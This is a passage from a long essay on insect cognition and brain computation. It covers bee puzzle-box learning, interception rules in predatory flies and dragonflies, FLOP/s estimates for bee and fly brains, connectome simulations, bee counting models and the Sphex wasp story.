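Bumblebees also roll balls without any sugar reward. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, describe bees that kept returning to an area with small balls and rolling them. If bees already like rolling balls, watching another bee may mainly have drawn the observers' attention to the balls, and they then had to learn only where to stop. An experimenter could test whether bees understand the task more generally by letting them find a ball at the edge of the platform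 together with sugar. A bee that understands the principle should start moving balls to the edge straight away.

Alice Bridges and colleagues (2024) used a puzzle box to test what bees can work out alone. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab, which turned the lid. The first push brought no reward. Untrained bees never opened the box, although some colonies had access to it for up to 24 days.

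The experimenters couldn't train demonstrators either until they added a temporary reward after the first step. Yet a third of the untrained bees paired with a demonstrator learned to open the box without ever getting that reward.

A bee would have great difficulty learning a task like this by trial and error. Suppose she pushes the blue tab by chance on one visit in a hundred, and then pushes the red one on one in a hundred of those visits. She will open the box about once in 10,000 visits. If pushing the blue tab also brought a reward, she would get one about every hundred visits and could learn one step at a time. The solution is only two pushes, so nearly all the difficulty is in finding it.

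Bridges and colleagues were studying culture, specifically whether bees can learn from others what they could not discover alone. The failures of bees without a demonstrator are more informative about planning, because a bee that could work out what the tabs do would not have needed one. These bees may have failed because they couldn't perceive how the parts fitted together, so the result shows only that bees did not plan their way into this box. The observers' success doesn't require planning either. A bee that follows a demonstrator can learn that a displaced blue tab soon leads to sugar, and the displaced tab can then act as a reward.

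### Catching something that moves

*Portia*'s prey sits still while the spider decides what to do, but an insect that catches others in flight has only a fraction of a second to decide. It could react to where the prey is or predict where the prey will be.

Suppose a fly crosses in front of a hunter from west to east at 1 metre a second, and is 1 metre due north when the hunter takes off at 2 metres a second. A hunter that always heads straight for the fly curves round behind it and catches it after 0.67 seconds. One that flies 30 degrees east of north catches it after 0.58 seconds. On the second course, the fly stays due north of the hunter as it gets nearer.

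The hunter can find this course without knowing the fly's speed or distance. It needs only to turn whenever the direction to the prey changes:

rate of turn = N × rate at which the direction to the prey rotates

where N is a constant. Engineers call this proportional navigation and use it to guide missiles. Samuel Fabian and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the flights of two predatory flies, the robber fly *Holcocephala fusca* and the killer fly *Coenosia attenuata*, as they attacked moving targets. They compared proportional navigation with two rules for chasing, one that heads straight for the target and one that keeps a fixed angle ahead of it. Only proportional navigation matched the timing and size of the flies' turns, with N at about 3 for the robber fly and 1.5 for the killer fly. These flies intercept prey on close to the fastest possible course, and a rule that only reacts accounts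 for it.

The rule takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per update in each of two planes. At 100 updates a second, that is 600 FLOP/s, not counting the computation needed to find the prey in the image.

Dragonflies appear to predict their prey's movement as well as react to it. Matteo Mischiati and colleagues (2015) tracked the head and body of dragonflies separately during interceptions. If the dragonflies had only been reacting, their turns should have followed changes in the prey's direction, but most of their steering did not. A dragonfly's body turned to line up with the prey's flight path, while its head turned to keep the prey in the same part of its view. The head movements came too early to be responses to what the dragonfly had just seen, so its brain must have been predicting both the prey's movement and the effect of its own turns. When the prey moved unexpectedly,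 the dragonfly responded after a delay, as it would by ordinary visual feedback.

Some of the steering may still be feedback control. Mischiati and colleagues suggest that the angle between head and body guides the body's turns, and a circuit could correct that angle without predicting anything. Keeping the head on the prey is harder to explain that way. If the prey moves across the view at 200 degrees a second and vision lags by 50 milliseconds, a head that only reacts will point 10 degrees behind. Assuming that the prey keeps going at the same speed fixes this:

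expected direction = last seen direction + (speed of rotation × delay)

This takes one multiplication and one addition. Predicting the effects of the dragonfly's own body turns takes a little more computation, but the prediction covers only a small part of a flight that lasts well under a second. An animal making these predictions is not comparing several possible courses of action.

Prediction can also be completely inflexible. Krause, Schulze and Schuster (2025), in *Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making*, describe how a male hoverfly intercepts a passing female. He sees her once, turns and accelerates, on built-in assumptions about her speed, her distance and his own acceleration. If she crosses at right angles, he should turn so that he meets her at the time t when

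½ × acceleration × t² = √(distance² + (her speed × t)²)

If a male assumes a distance of 0.7 metres, an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared and a female flying at 8 metres a second, he should turn by 81 degrees. For an object flying at half that speed he should turn by 60 degrees, but he still turns by 81 and misses. Experimenters found errors of this kind when they showed males objects that broke the assumptions.

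Krause and colleagues contrast this with archerfish, which dash to the spot where falling prey will land. Adult fish learned an artificial rule linking the prey's first movements to where food would appear, and applied it to starting positions they hadn't trained on. A similar experiment with prey that always swerves in the same unnatural way would show whether dragonflies can relearn their predictions.

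### Does the animal know what it will get?

No insect or spider seems to have passed the kind of outcome devaluation test used on rats, which shows whether an animal stops working for a reward that has become worthless. Published results come close in several ways.

The nearest result is in crickets. Makoto Mizunami and colleagues (2019) trained thirsty crickets to associate a cue with water, then let them drink until they were no longer thirsty. After moderate training, the crickets responded less to the cue. After long training they kept responding, much as overtrained rats keep pressing a lever. In 2006, Bertram Gerber and Thomas Hendel reported a similar result in fruit fly larvae. Larvae that had learned to link an odour with sugar approached the odour on a plain plate, but not on a plate that held as much sugar as in training.

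Both results suggest that the insects compare an expected outcome with their current situation, which a reflex does not involve. But in each case the animal learned what a cue predicts, as the hungry and thirsty flies in the previous section did. Neither experiment tested whether the animal knew what results its own actions would have.

Experiments on *Portia* that Cross and colleagues review also provide evidence about expectations. After a spider got ready to attack a lure, a shutter hid the lure for 90 seconds. Fewer spiders attacked if the shutter opened on a different kind of prey, but changing only the orientation of the same prey made no detectable difference. In a version with a detour, spiders were less likely to finish the journey after some changes in the number of prey, such as from one to two or from two to six. They didn't react to a change from three to four or from three to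 six.

So the spider remembers something about its target, for up to 21 minutes in the detour version. It doesn't seem to use this memory to weigh up a reward. Spiders held back whether the number of prey went up or down, although more prey should usually be worth more. They may have been responding to the mismatch itself, which is a sensible precaution for an animal whose prey can bite.

Another experiment in the same review gives some support for the link between act and outcome. A *Portia* on a small island in a tray of water could leave by leaping or by swimming. The experimenters decided in advance which method would work, then used a scoop to make waves that pushed the spider forward if it chose that method and back if it chose the other. Spiders that succeeded usually used the same method to cross the next stretch of water, and those that failed usually switched.

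Species that hunt by trying out different signals on other spiders' webs solved this problem, while two related species that aren't known to hunt this way did not. Cross and colleagues suggest that the ability to learn by trial and error evolved for hunting and could then be used for other problems. The spiders learned from the result of a single attempt, but they could have done this by following the rule "repeat what worked, otherwise switch", which requires remembering only one fact and no sense of the outcome's value.

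The most relevant study on the value of the outcome is *Odour priming of a mosquito-specialist predator's vision-based detouring decisions* (Cross and Jackson, 2021). The East African jumping spider *Evarcha culicivora* prefers mosquitoes that have recently fed on blood, and it chose detours according to whether they led to preferred or less preferred prey. But the spider already had this preference, and a devaluation test would have to change it and then see whether the spider changed its route before meeting the prey again. The experimenter would also have to hide the prey when the spider chooses, since a spider that can see unappealing prey doesn't need to remember where each path leads.

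### The grades each animal has reached

| Animal | Feedback control | Goal held internally | Goal-directed in the strict sense | Planning over unseen steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Fruit fly | Yes | Yes, a remembered direction | Partly, for cues and not for actions | Not shown |
| Desert ant, honeybee | Yes | Yes, a home vector | Not shown | Disputed for the honeybee |
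| Bumblebee | Yes | Yes, vectors and probably the ball's position | Not shown | Not shown, and untrained bees failed the puzzle box |
| Robber fly, killer fly | Yes | Not needed for pursuit | Not shown | Not shown |
| Dragonfly | Yes | Briefly, as a prediction of the prey's movement | Not shown | Not shown |
| *Portia* | Yes | Yes, prey out of sight | Partly, for expected prey and not for its value | Partly, on routes it has seen in full |

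"Not shown" mostly means that nobody has done the right experiment. The bumblebees' failure with the puzzle box is one of the few negative results, and it involved only one device. *Portia* is the only animal in the table with good evidence of choosing a route several steps long before setting out. It does choose, but it could do so by following the rods by eye, and almost all the experiments come from a small group of researchers connected with Robert Jackson's laboratory in New Zealand. Having an independent team repeat the detour test with the route shown in separate pieces would be more informative than testing another species on the old apparatus.

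## How much computing an insect brain does

Written as equations, the steering and homing circuits take only a few thousand FLOP/s to run. But the second step of the five-step argument, that small brains do little computing, is about whole brains.

### Counting synapses and neurons

Eleni Shor, posting as guicost on the forum LessWrong in 2021, worked out an estimate for the honeybee. She adapted a method that Joe Carlsmith had developed for the human brain, which Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* summarises. It adds the cost of passing signals between neurons to the cost of working out when each neuron fires:

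FLOP/s = (synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

For the bee, Shor used a billion synapses and a million neurons. She took the other quantities from Carlsmith, who gives a range for each, and used a middle value. The table below shows her result alongside the results from the low and high ends of the ranges.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
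| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| All synapses, FLOP/s | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All neurons, FLOP/s | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| Whole brain, FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

One FLOP per signal is enough to add the signal's effect to the receiving neuron's voltage, and the higher values allow for complications. The central value of 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron would allow ten operations a thousand times a second. A million FLOP/s would be enough for a detailed model of the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think unnecessary.

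The estimate depends less on the bee's own numbers than on those borrowed from humans. Marshall and Barron estimate that a bee has under half a billion synapses, but halving Shor's synapse count would lower the central total by only about 12%. The assumption that a bee's neurons behave like a person's is weaker. Shor says she is very uncertain about it and notes that small animals' neurons may signal faster. If a bee's synapses passed ten signals a second on average, the central total would be about 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

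Some models of neurons need far more computing power. Open Philanthropy mentions deep networks trained to imitate a single neuron, which could imply 10²¹ FLOP/s for the human brain, or about 10¹⁰ per neuron. At that rate, a million neurons would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The requirement could also be lower, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a program might not need to imitate each one.

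### What the figure means

A brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure its FLOP/s as they would a chip's. Carlsmith instead estimates how much arithmetic would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does, though a better-designed program might need far less. On this reading, 13 billion FLOP/s would probably be enough to run a bee's brain in software, if anyone knew how to write the software.

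That is little by the standards of computer hardware. Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip from 2017, can do up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly 7,000 times the central estimate and 90 times the high one. So the claim that small brains do little computing holds across most of the uncertainty in the table. It would be wrong only if something like the deep-network models were necessary, in which case matching a bee's brain would take about a hundred such chips.

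A cruder method ignores the neurons and counts one operation per synapse, 100 times a second. With a billion synapses, that gives 10¹¹ operations a second. One rough estimate of the time a bee takes to mature is a million seconds, or about 12 days, which brings the total to 10¹⁷ operations. Shor's central rate gives 1.3 × 10¹⁶ over the same period, about an eighth as much.

The gap arises mostly because Shor counts only the signals that arrive at a synapse, while the cruder method counts every moment at which one could have arrived. A synapse may be able to pass 100 signals a second, but on Carlsmith's figures it averages one or fewer. The cruder method therefore suits hardware that recalculates every connection at every step, as graphics chips usually do with artificial networks, but it overestimates the computing a brain does. The gap would be larger if Shor did not count ten operations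 per signal instead of one and add the neurons' own operations.

Both lifetime totals include everything the brain does while the bee sits in the dark hive, so neither measures learning. According to Marshall and Barron, a bee learns to navigate around her hive in about twenty minutes of structured flight. At the central rate, her brain does about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations in that time, which a V100 could do in under a fifth of a second.

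### A whole fly brain in software

The fruit fly provides a check because researchers have mapped its brain and run the map as a program. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024), Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues reconstructed 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. They estimate the whole brain has about 130 million synapses, including those they could not assign to a pair of reconstructed neurons. Applying Shor's central values to the larger count gives about 1.8 billion FLOP/s for the fly, some 250,000 times the arithmetic in the simplified steering model.

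Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of this map into a running model with 127,400 neurons. The neurons missing from the earlier version were mostly light receptors, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level. When an upstream neuron fires, the voltage rises or falls in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The team took the electrical properties from earlier work and left one number free, the strength of a single synapse, rather than training the network.

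They then switched on the neurons that taste sugar and watched a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the fly's proboscis to feed. With the real wiring, MN9 fired in every simulation when the sugar neurons fired 100 times a second. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. So the behaviour depends on the wiring, not just on the size of the network.

The team also predicted which of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and tested the predictions by activating those cells with light in living flies. The model picked out 11 types, 10 of which did cause extension, and missed four others that also did. Its predictions were 95% correct, but predicting "no" every time would have scored 87% because most cell types have no effect, so it is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm.

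The amount of arithmetic depends heavily on how the program runs. The model ran in a simulator called Brian2, which by default moves forward in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. If updating a neuron takes ten operations per step, 127,400 neurons need about 13 billion FLOP/s, seven times the estimate for the fly from Shor's values. But the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, and even strong sugar stimulation activated only 455. If those fired 100 times a second through about 390 synapses each, they would send 18 million signals a second. A program that did ten operations per signal and skipped the silent neurons would need about 180 million FLOP/s for the same behaviour.

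FLOP/s figures also leave out the difficulty of moving signals around. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, note that real brains have sparse, irregular wiring, which ordinary computers handle poorly. They fitted the fly's connectome onto 12 of Intel's brain-like Loihi 2 chips, but had to work around the limited memory for each neuron's incoming and outgoing connections. *FPGAFly* (2026) reports fitting a fly connectome with 166,700 neurons onto a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. A simulated bee brain with a billion synapses would need about 5 gigabytes just to store them, at four bytes for each synapse's address and one for its strength.

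The neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model never fire spontaneously, so switching on a cell that inhibits others has no effect unless something else has already excited those cells. The model also lacks neuromodulators, the slower chemical signals, such as dopamine, that change how circuits respond. These signals let hunger and thirst determine which of its memories a fly acts on, so the model could not reproduce a fly's loss of interest in sugar after a meal. The successful tests covered feeding and grooming, which are responses to a taste or touch, and did not examine goals that the fly holds internally.

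### Giving the simulated brain a body

Newer work puts simulated nervous systems into simulated bodies. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation of 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord, using parameter values that Shiu and colleagues had published. The body's movements change its sensory input, as in a real animal. When the simulated fly met an odour while foraging, a dopamine signal weakened some synapses leaving its mushroom body, and afterwards the fly turned away from that odour. The experimenters chose the learning rule, but the wiring converted the weakened synapses into a turn.

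*The cyborg fly* (2026) uses the wiring of two fly nervous systems, a female's with 155,858 neurons and a male's with 166,700. Reflexes worked when they passed through the simulated body. Coordinated movement needed engineered help, including a separate walking controller that takes commands from neurons descending from the brain, and a trained flight controller that takes its turning commands from one such neuron. The wiring could signal which way to go, but other software worked out how to move the legs and wings.

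With that division, steering takes little computing, but it also means that nobody has yet shown that a fly's complete wiring, simulated with simple neurons, can produce walking or flight on its own. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the connectome as the structure of a controller that then learns to move a simulated body. Its success is evidence that the wiring is a workable starting point, but because the controller had to learn, it doesn't show that the wiring already contains the skill.

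The maps also differ. The female and male nervous systems have similar numbers of neurons, but the female map has 41.8 million synapses and the male map has 124 million. Flies of the same species are unlikely to differ threefold, so much of the gap probably comes from how the teams detected and counted synapses. *The cyborg fly* reproduced the proboscis response almost exactly on the 2024 brain map, but the response was only about half as strong on the female nervous system map.

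The 2019 model in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* had 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses, and simulated the brain only at rest. In *The case for emulating insect brains*, Collins (2018) thought that biologically realistic simulations of entire insect nervous systems could be achievable within 20 years. He wanted detailed models of each neuron's electrical behaviour, which current simulations do not attempt. At a million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating a fly brain this way would take about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, far less than one graphics chip can do. The main obstacle is finding out what to simulate. The roundworm's 302 neurons have had a wiring diagram for decades, yet *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that BAAIWorm, an ambitious simulation of the worm in its surroundings, covers only 136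 of them.

### A bee and an image classifier

Shor wanted to know whether brains are a good guide to the computing power AI needs, so she compared bees with an image classifier on a similar task. The bee data came from an experiment published in 2004, in which bees flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four pictures in the next chamber. They first learned to land on the picture identical to the sample. In the hardest test, the right answer was a different picture of the same kind of thing, such as another landscape or another star-shaped flower. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing, although nobody had trained them to group pictures by kind.

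For the classifier, Shor used a network from 2019 called ResNet-12, which learned new categories from one example each and chose correctly among five of them 72.8% of the time. She estimated that the bees' 60% with four choices was equivalent to about 55% with five. The costs were:

- Bee: a third of the brain, at about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s for five seconds, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per choice.
- Network: about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture.

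By these figures, the bee used a thousand times as much computation. Both inputs to the bee's estimate are rough. Shor reasoned that a visit to the maze took less than 30 seconds and chose five seconds "somewhat arbitrarily". She counted only the mushroom bodies, leaving out the 430,000 neurons that process input from the eyes. Including those neurons would more than double the estimate, while assuming the choice took one second would cut it to a fifth.

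Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who summarised the post in his Alignment Newsletter, thought the comparison favoured the network. Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, while the network needs only the features that help it classify. Bees probably cope with a wider range of images. A bee may also know the right picture but land on the wrong one because it wants to do something else, so a bee that lands correctly 60% of the time might recognise the right picture 90% of the time. Shah guessed that accounting for these points would shrink the gap by a factor of about 50, which leaves the bee using 20 times as much computing as the network. Shor agreed that the comparison was "stacked against bees".

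Another commenter objected that the comparison leaves out the computing used to train the network. The bees' training took three days and about 80 rewards each, but the comparison also omits their ancestors' evolution.

The comparison is now out of date as evidence about AI. Shor picked this network because its accuracy was the lowest on the list and so the closest to the bees', and others on the list already reached about 90%. The comparison still shows the problem with attributing a third of a brain's computing to a single task. About 770,000 of the bee's 810,000 neurons are in the optic lobes and mushroom bodies. If computing is proportional to the number of neurons, the bee uses about 95% of its computing to see and to link what it senses to reward, whatever the task.

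### Counting with four units

Honeybees can count to about four. *Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018) describes bees that flew past a row of tents to a feeder between the third and fourth tents. When the experimenters moved the tents closer together, about three quarters of the bees flew the usual distance, but a quarter landed after the third tent. In a tunnel where the spacing between landmarks kept changing, bees learned to look for food after a set number of landmarks, up to four.

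An older computer model of counting needed 530 units, 50 of them for input, to estimate up to five items from an image. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, did this with four units by assuming that the bee flies over the items one at a time, a centimetre or two away. At that distance, a unit that sees a cone 60 degrees wide covers a spot only 1.2 to 2.3 centimetres across. The brightness of that spot changes as the bee flies over the items, so the network can count them by adding up the changes.

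The units work as follows:

1. The brightness unit responds whenever the spot gets lighter or darker.
2. The brightness memory gets a strong signal from it, so any recent change pushes it close to its maximum.
3. The counting memory gets a weak signal, so it rises a little with each change.
4. The evaluation unit subtracts the counting memory from the brightness memory.

Suppose the brightness memory stays at 1 and each change adds 0.03 to the counting memory. Each item causes two changes, one when the bee reaches it and one when she leaves it. The evaluation is 0.88 after two items, 0.82 after three and 0.76 after four. A bee looking for two items rather than four can leave whenever the evaluation drops below 0.8, which is about the threshold that Vasas and Chittka used. The 0.03 is invented, and the example ignores the fading of both memories. One update takes fewer than ten operations,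 so 100 updates a second take less than 1,000 FLOP/s.

The model made the same choices as a real bee when given what that bee had seen along her recorded flight path. It also matched the pattern of successes in an experiment where bees had to choose the smaller of two numbers, with an empty sheet as zero, except that the model chose zero over two and the bees did not.

In the model, the bee can judge each picture on its own, without comparing two pictures or having a concept of number. If the model is right, bees should therefore be unable to learn to choose the middle of three numbers. They should also underestimate if something delays them partway through a scan, because the counting memory fades.

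Vasas and Chittka expect that a real brain would need more than the four neurons in their circuit to overcome noise. They set the strengths of the connections by hand and did not test how the circuit copes with unusual input. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* examines how such connections could be learned, and uses only one neuron, though a more complicated one. The count of four also leaves out whatever keeps the bee flying close to the pattern and stops her visiting the same item twice.

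*Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* (MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues, 2020) supports the assumption about flying from item to item. Smaller bees can also tell quantities apart, though not very well. In *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?*, Eckert, Bohn and Spaethe (2021) trained a stingless species to expect sugar on cards with either one or four shapes. The bees later chose the correct number 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When number conflicted with colour or total area, their choices were no better than chance.

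### Moving to simplify the view

Scanning also helps bees to recognise patterns. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of how a bee tells a plus sign from a multiplication sign. The model's simulated eye sweeps sideways across the pattern and takes in five overlapping patches in turn. The signals pass through layers of 5,625, 625, 250 and 50 cells, then to the Kenyon cells and a single output cell in the mushroom body.

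Each cell in the layer of 50 receives signals from five cells in the layer before it, with a different delay for each. When a bar at one particular angle moves across the view in one particular direction, it excites the five cells in turn and the delays make their signals arrive together, so the cell responds strongly. The cells developed a range of preferences during training, as simple rules adjusted their connections in response to 50,000 image patches from photographs of flowers and natural scenes, without any reward.

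How well the model did depended on how it moved:

| How the simulated bee looked | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Lower left corner, normal speed | At least 98% |
| Lower half, normal speed | At least 96% |
| Faster scan | 70% |
| Whole pattern, normal speed | 60–63% |
| No movement | 60% |

Real bumblebees also tend to scan the lower part of these patterns. The lower half of a plus sign is mainly a vertical bar, while the lower half of a multiplication sign is two slanted bars, so they excite different cells. When a bee scans the whole of each pattern, the groups of cells that respond overlap more and are harder to tell apart. Choosing where to look therefore lets a bee distinguish the patterns with a smaller network than it would otherwise need, but scanning takes time. *Portia* similarly spends minutes looking at a detour before setting off.

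The model still performed above chance, even at telling human faces apart, when its 50-cell layer had only 36 cells. In University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, Chittka calls the minimum numbers of neurons "staggeringly small". But those 36 cells are one narrow layer, with more than 6,000 cells before it and the Kenyon cells after it. If every cell in the layer of 625 connects to every cell in the layer of 250, that step alone takes about 300,000 operations per scan. That is far fewer than Shor's 20 billion for one choice, but about 300 times as many as four units use in a full second of counting.

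MaBouDi and colleagues also found a task that real bees can learn but their model could not. Each quarter of a pattern has bars at a different angle, and the correct answer depends on the arrangement of all four quarters. The simulated bee scanned only the lower half of the pattern. To solve the task, a bee must combine what she sees in several places, and the model's cell count leaves out the cells that do this.

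## What larger brains add: stored knowledge and generality

If a few hundred cells can steer an insect home, what does an animal gain from a brain thousands of times larger? A common answer is flexibility, and the usual evidence that insects lack it comes from a wasp.

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes inside briefly, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Henri Fabre reported moving the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She brought it back to the entrance and went in alone again. He did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the wasp famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, for which Hofstadter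 coined the word "sphexish".

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back and found that Fabre's results were mixed, since wasps in a second colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. A 1931 popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described the forty repeats and, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that broke the routine. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed that book in his references when he retold the story in 1963, but left out the American wasp and Fabre's name. Dennett and Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge, and many others repeated the story after them. Meanwhile, biologists had run the test on other wasps.

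| Experimenter | Species | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | Broke the routine on each of three days, after about four to seven repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats, then broke the routine |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the routine, 5 stopped looking for the prey, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

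The best test is Brockmann's, and it shows that the rigidity is real. Of the 22 wasps that either finished the test or broke the routine, 12 were still repeating it after 15 moves. But the repeats sometimes serve a purpose. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, and have to learn a new way of turning if they skip it. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily gets stuck in the burrow when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

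Digger wasps are much more flexible about other parts of nesting. Baerends gave *A. adriaansei*, the species that repeated itself up to 20 times, plaster nests in which he could change the number of caterpillars. A wasp tending several nests visited each one, checked the larva and the remaining food, and adjusted how much she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, which uses the species' current name, *A. pubescens*, reports that a female can maintain up to nine burrows at once. After inspecting a burrow, she may bring more food, wait because the egg has not hatched, abandon the nest because it has parasites, or empty it and start again.

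Animals with much larger brains have similar blind spots. *The role of cognition in nesting* notes that some birds will retrieve an object near their nest that only resembles an egg. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, describes the reed warbler, which can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own by subtle differences but will raise a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young. This is probably because warblers reject most cuckoo eggs, so they seldom meet a cuckoo chick and there is little selection for recognising one. An animal's rigid habits therefore reflect which mistakes reduced its ancestors' survival or reproduction, and are a poor guide to the size of its brain.

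### How far bees carry a rule to new cases

A better test of flexibility is to teach an animal a rule and see how far it can extend the rule to new cases. In 2009 Hans Gross and colleagues trained honeybees to look at a pattern of two or three shapes and then, in a Y-shaped maze, choose the pattern with the same number. Without further training, the bees could also choose correctly between three and four shapes, but not between four and five, five and six, or four and six.

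The last failure, on four against six, is the most informative. *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* (Gatto, Loukola and Agrillo, 2021) describes two systems that animals may use to judge number. One estimates quantities roughly, with an accuracy that depends on the ratio between them. The other tracks individual objects, up to three or four. A system that depends only on the ratio should have managed four against six, because the bees had learned two against three, which has the same ratio. The failure fits a limit on how many items a bee can track. Researchers have proposed the same limit for people and fish, so it is not peculiar to small brains.

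The limit also depends on training. In 2019 Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained honeybees to tell four items from larger numbers. Bees that were only rewarded with sugar for correct choices did not learn the task, but bees that also got a bitter liquid for wrong choices learned to tell four from five. Bees may therefore have failed earlier partly because they took too little care over difficult choices.

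Bees can also learn things in training that they don't do unprompted. Gatto and colleagues describe a test in which Howard's team offered untrained foraging honeybees 13 pairs of quantities of artificial flowers. The bees preferred the larger quantity only when the smaller one was a single flower. They may have noticed the difference in the other pairs and had no preference, but either way they did not use number where it would have helped them find more food.

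### More of the same

In *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argue that much of the extra tissue in a large brain adds little that is new. Large animals need larger neurons for basic physical reasons. Large brains also contain more copies of the same circuits, which make the senses more precise, perception more detailed and memory larger, and allow more parallel processing. They doubt that these gains produce the leaps in ability people tend to associate with brain size. *Brain architecture of the largest living land arthropod, the Giant Robber Crab* quotes them as saying that most growth in sensory and motor areas brings "more of the same".

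Such gains use up neurons quickly. If cells make independent random errors, averaging the signals of *n* cells reduces the error by a factor of √*n*, so a tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many cells. An eye that resolves twice the detail in both directions needs four times as many cells to cover the same view. In Ardin and colleagues' formula for recognising views, memory grows in proportion to the number of Kenyon cells, so 17 times as many cells hold about 17 times as many views, if the same number of cells respond to each one.

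This supports half of the argument's fourth step. Broad knowledge takes a lot of hardware, because each new memory needs storage space. But Chittka and Niven say less about generality, and they suggest it may depend more on how the parts of a brain are organised and connected than on how many neurons it has.

### Changing how information flows

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, develop that suggestion into a theory. They argue that what kinds of thinking can evolve depends on "control flow", meaning the routes by which information moves through a nervous system between sensing and acting. They propose five arrangements, each building on the one before:

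- *Decentralised*: a net of neurons with no brain, as in hydras, where nearby sensors and muscles interact. It can support simple learning, such as getting used to a harmless touch.
- *Centralised*: a brain that passes signals mostly one way, from the senses to the muscles, as in roundworms. It can combine several senses and learn that a cue matters only in some contexts.
- *Recurrent*: a brain in which later stages feed back to earlier ones, as in insects. Activity can continue after its cause has gone, which gives the animal a working memory and lets it learn relations between things separated in time.
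- *Laminated*: several recurrent systems working in parallel on the same information, as in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus. Learning can change which route a task takes.
- *Reflective*: a brain that can represent its own control flow and change it to suit the task, as in humans.

A recurrent brain needs fewer connections but does the same amount of arithmetic. Suppose a task takes ten rounds of processing by 1,000 cells, each connected to every cell in the next round. A chain of ten separate stages needs about 10 million connections. A loop that reuses one stage ten times needs 1 million, though both do about 10 million operations. The loop takes up less tissue, but it can't accept a new input until it has finished, while the chain can accept one at every step. Barron and colleagues think savings like this drove the changes, rather than any immediate gain in intelligence.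 The new abilities came later, when evolution made use of the new arrangement.

The theory fits what small animals can do. The fly's compass bump persists because cells in the ring keep exciting and inhibiting one another, and a fly relies on the bump when it holds a goal direction. Nobody has shown that the roundworm, whose signals flow mostly one way, can hold a goal internally. But a fly also has several hundred times as many neurons as a roundworm, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the loops or the number of neurons matters. Barron and colleagues offer only a possible account of how the changes happened, since brains do not fossilise.

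If they are right, the fourth step needs changing. A bigger brain with the same arrangement would know more without becoming much more general, while a rearranged one might become more general with little extra hardware. Rearranging has drawbacks, however. Barron and colleagues point out that recurrent networks are harder to train and need more training before they are useful.

Dornhaus is less willing to rule out that size matters. She points out that human brains use the same cell types and genes as other animals' brains, and that enough extra cells or connections may produce abilities that differ in kind.

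### Neuron numbers and flexible behaviour

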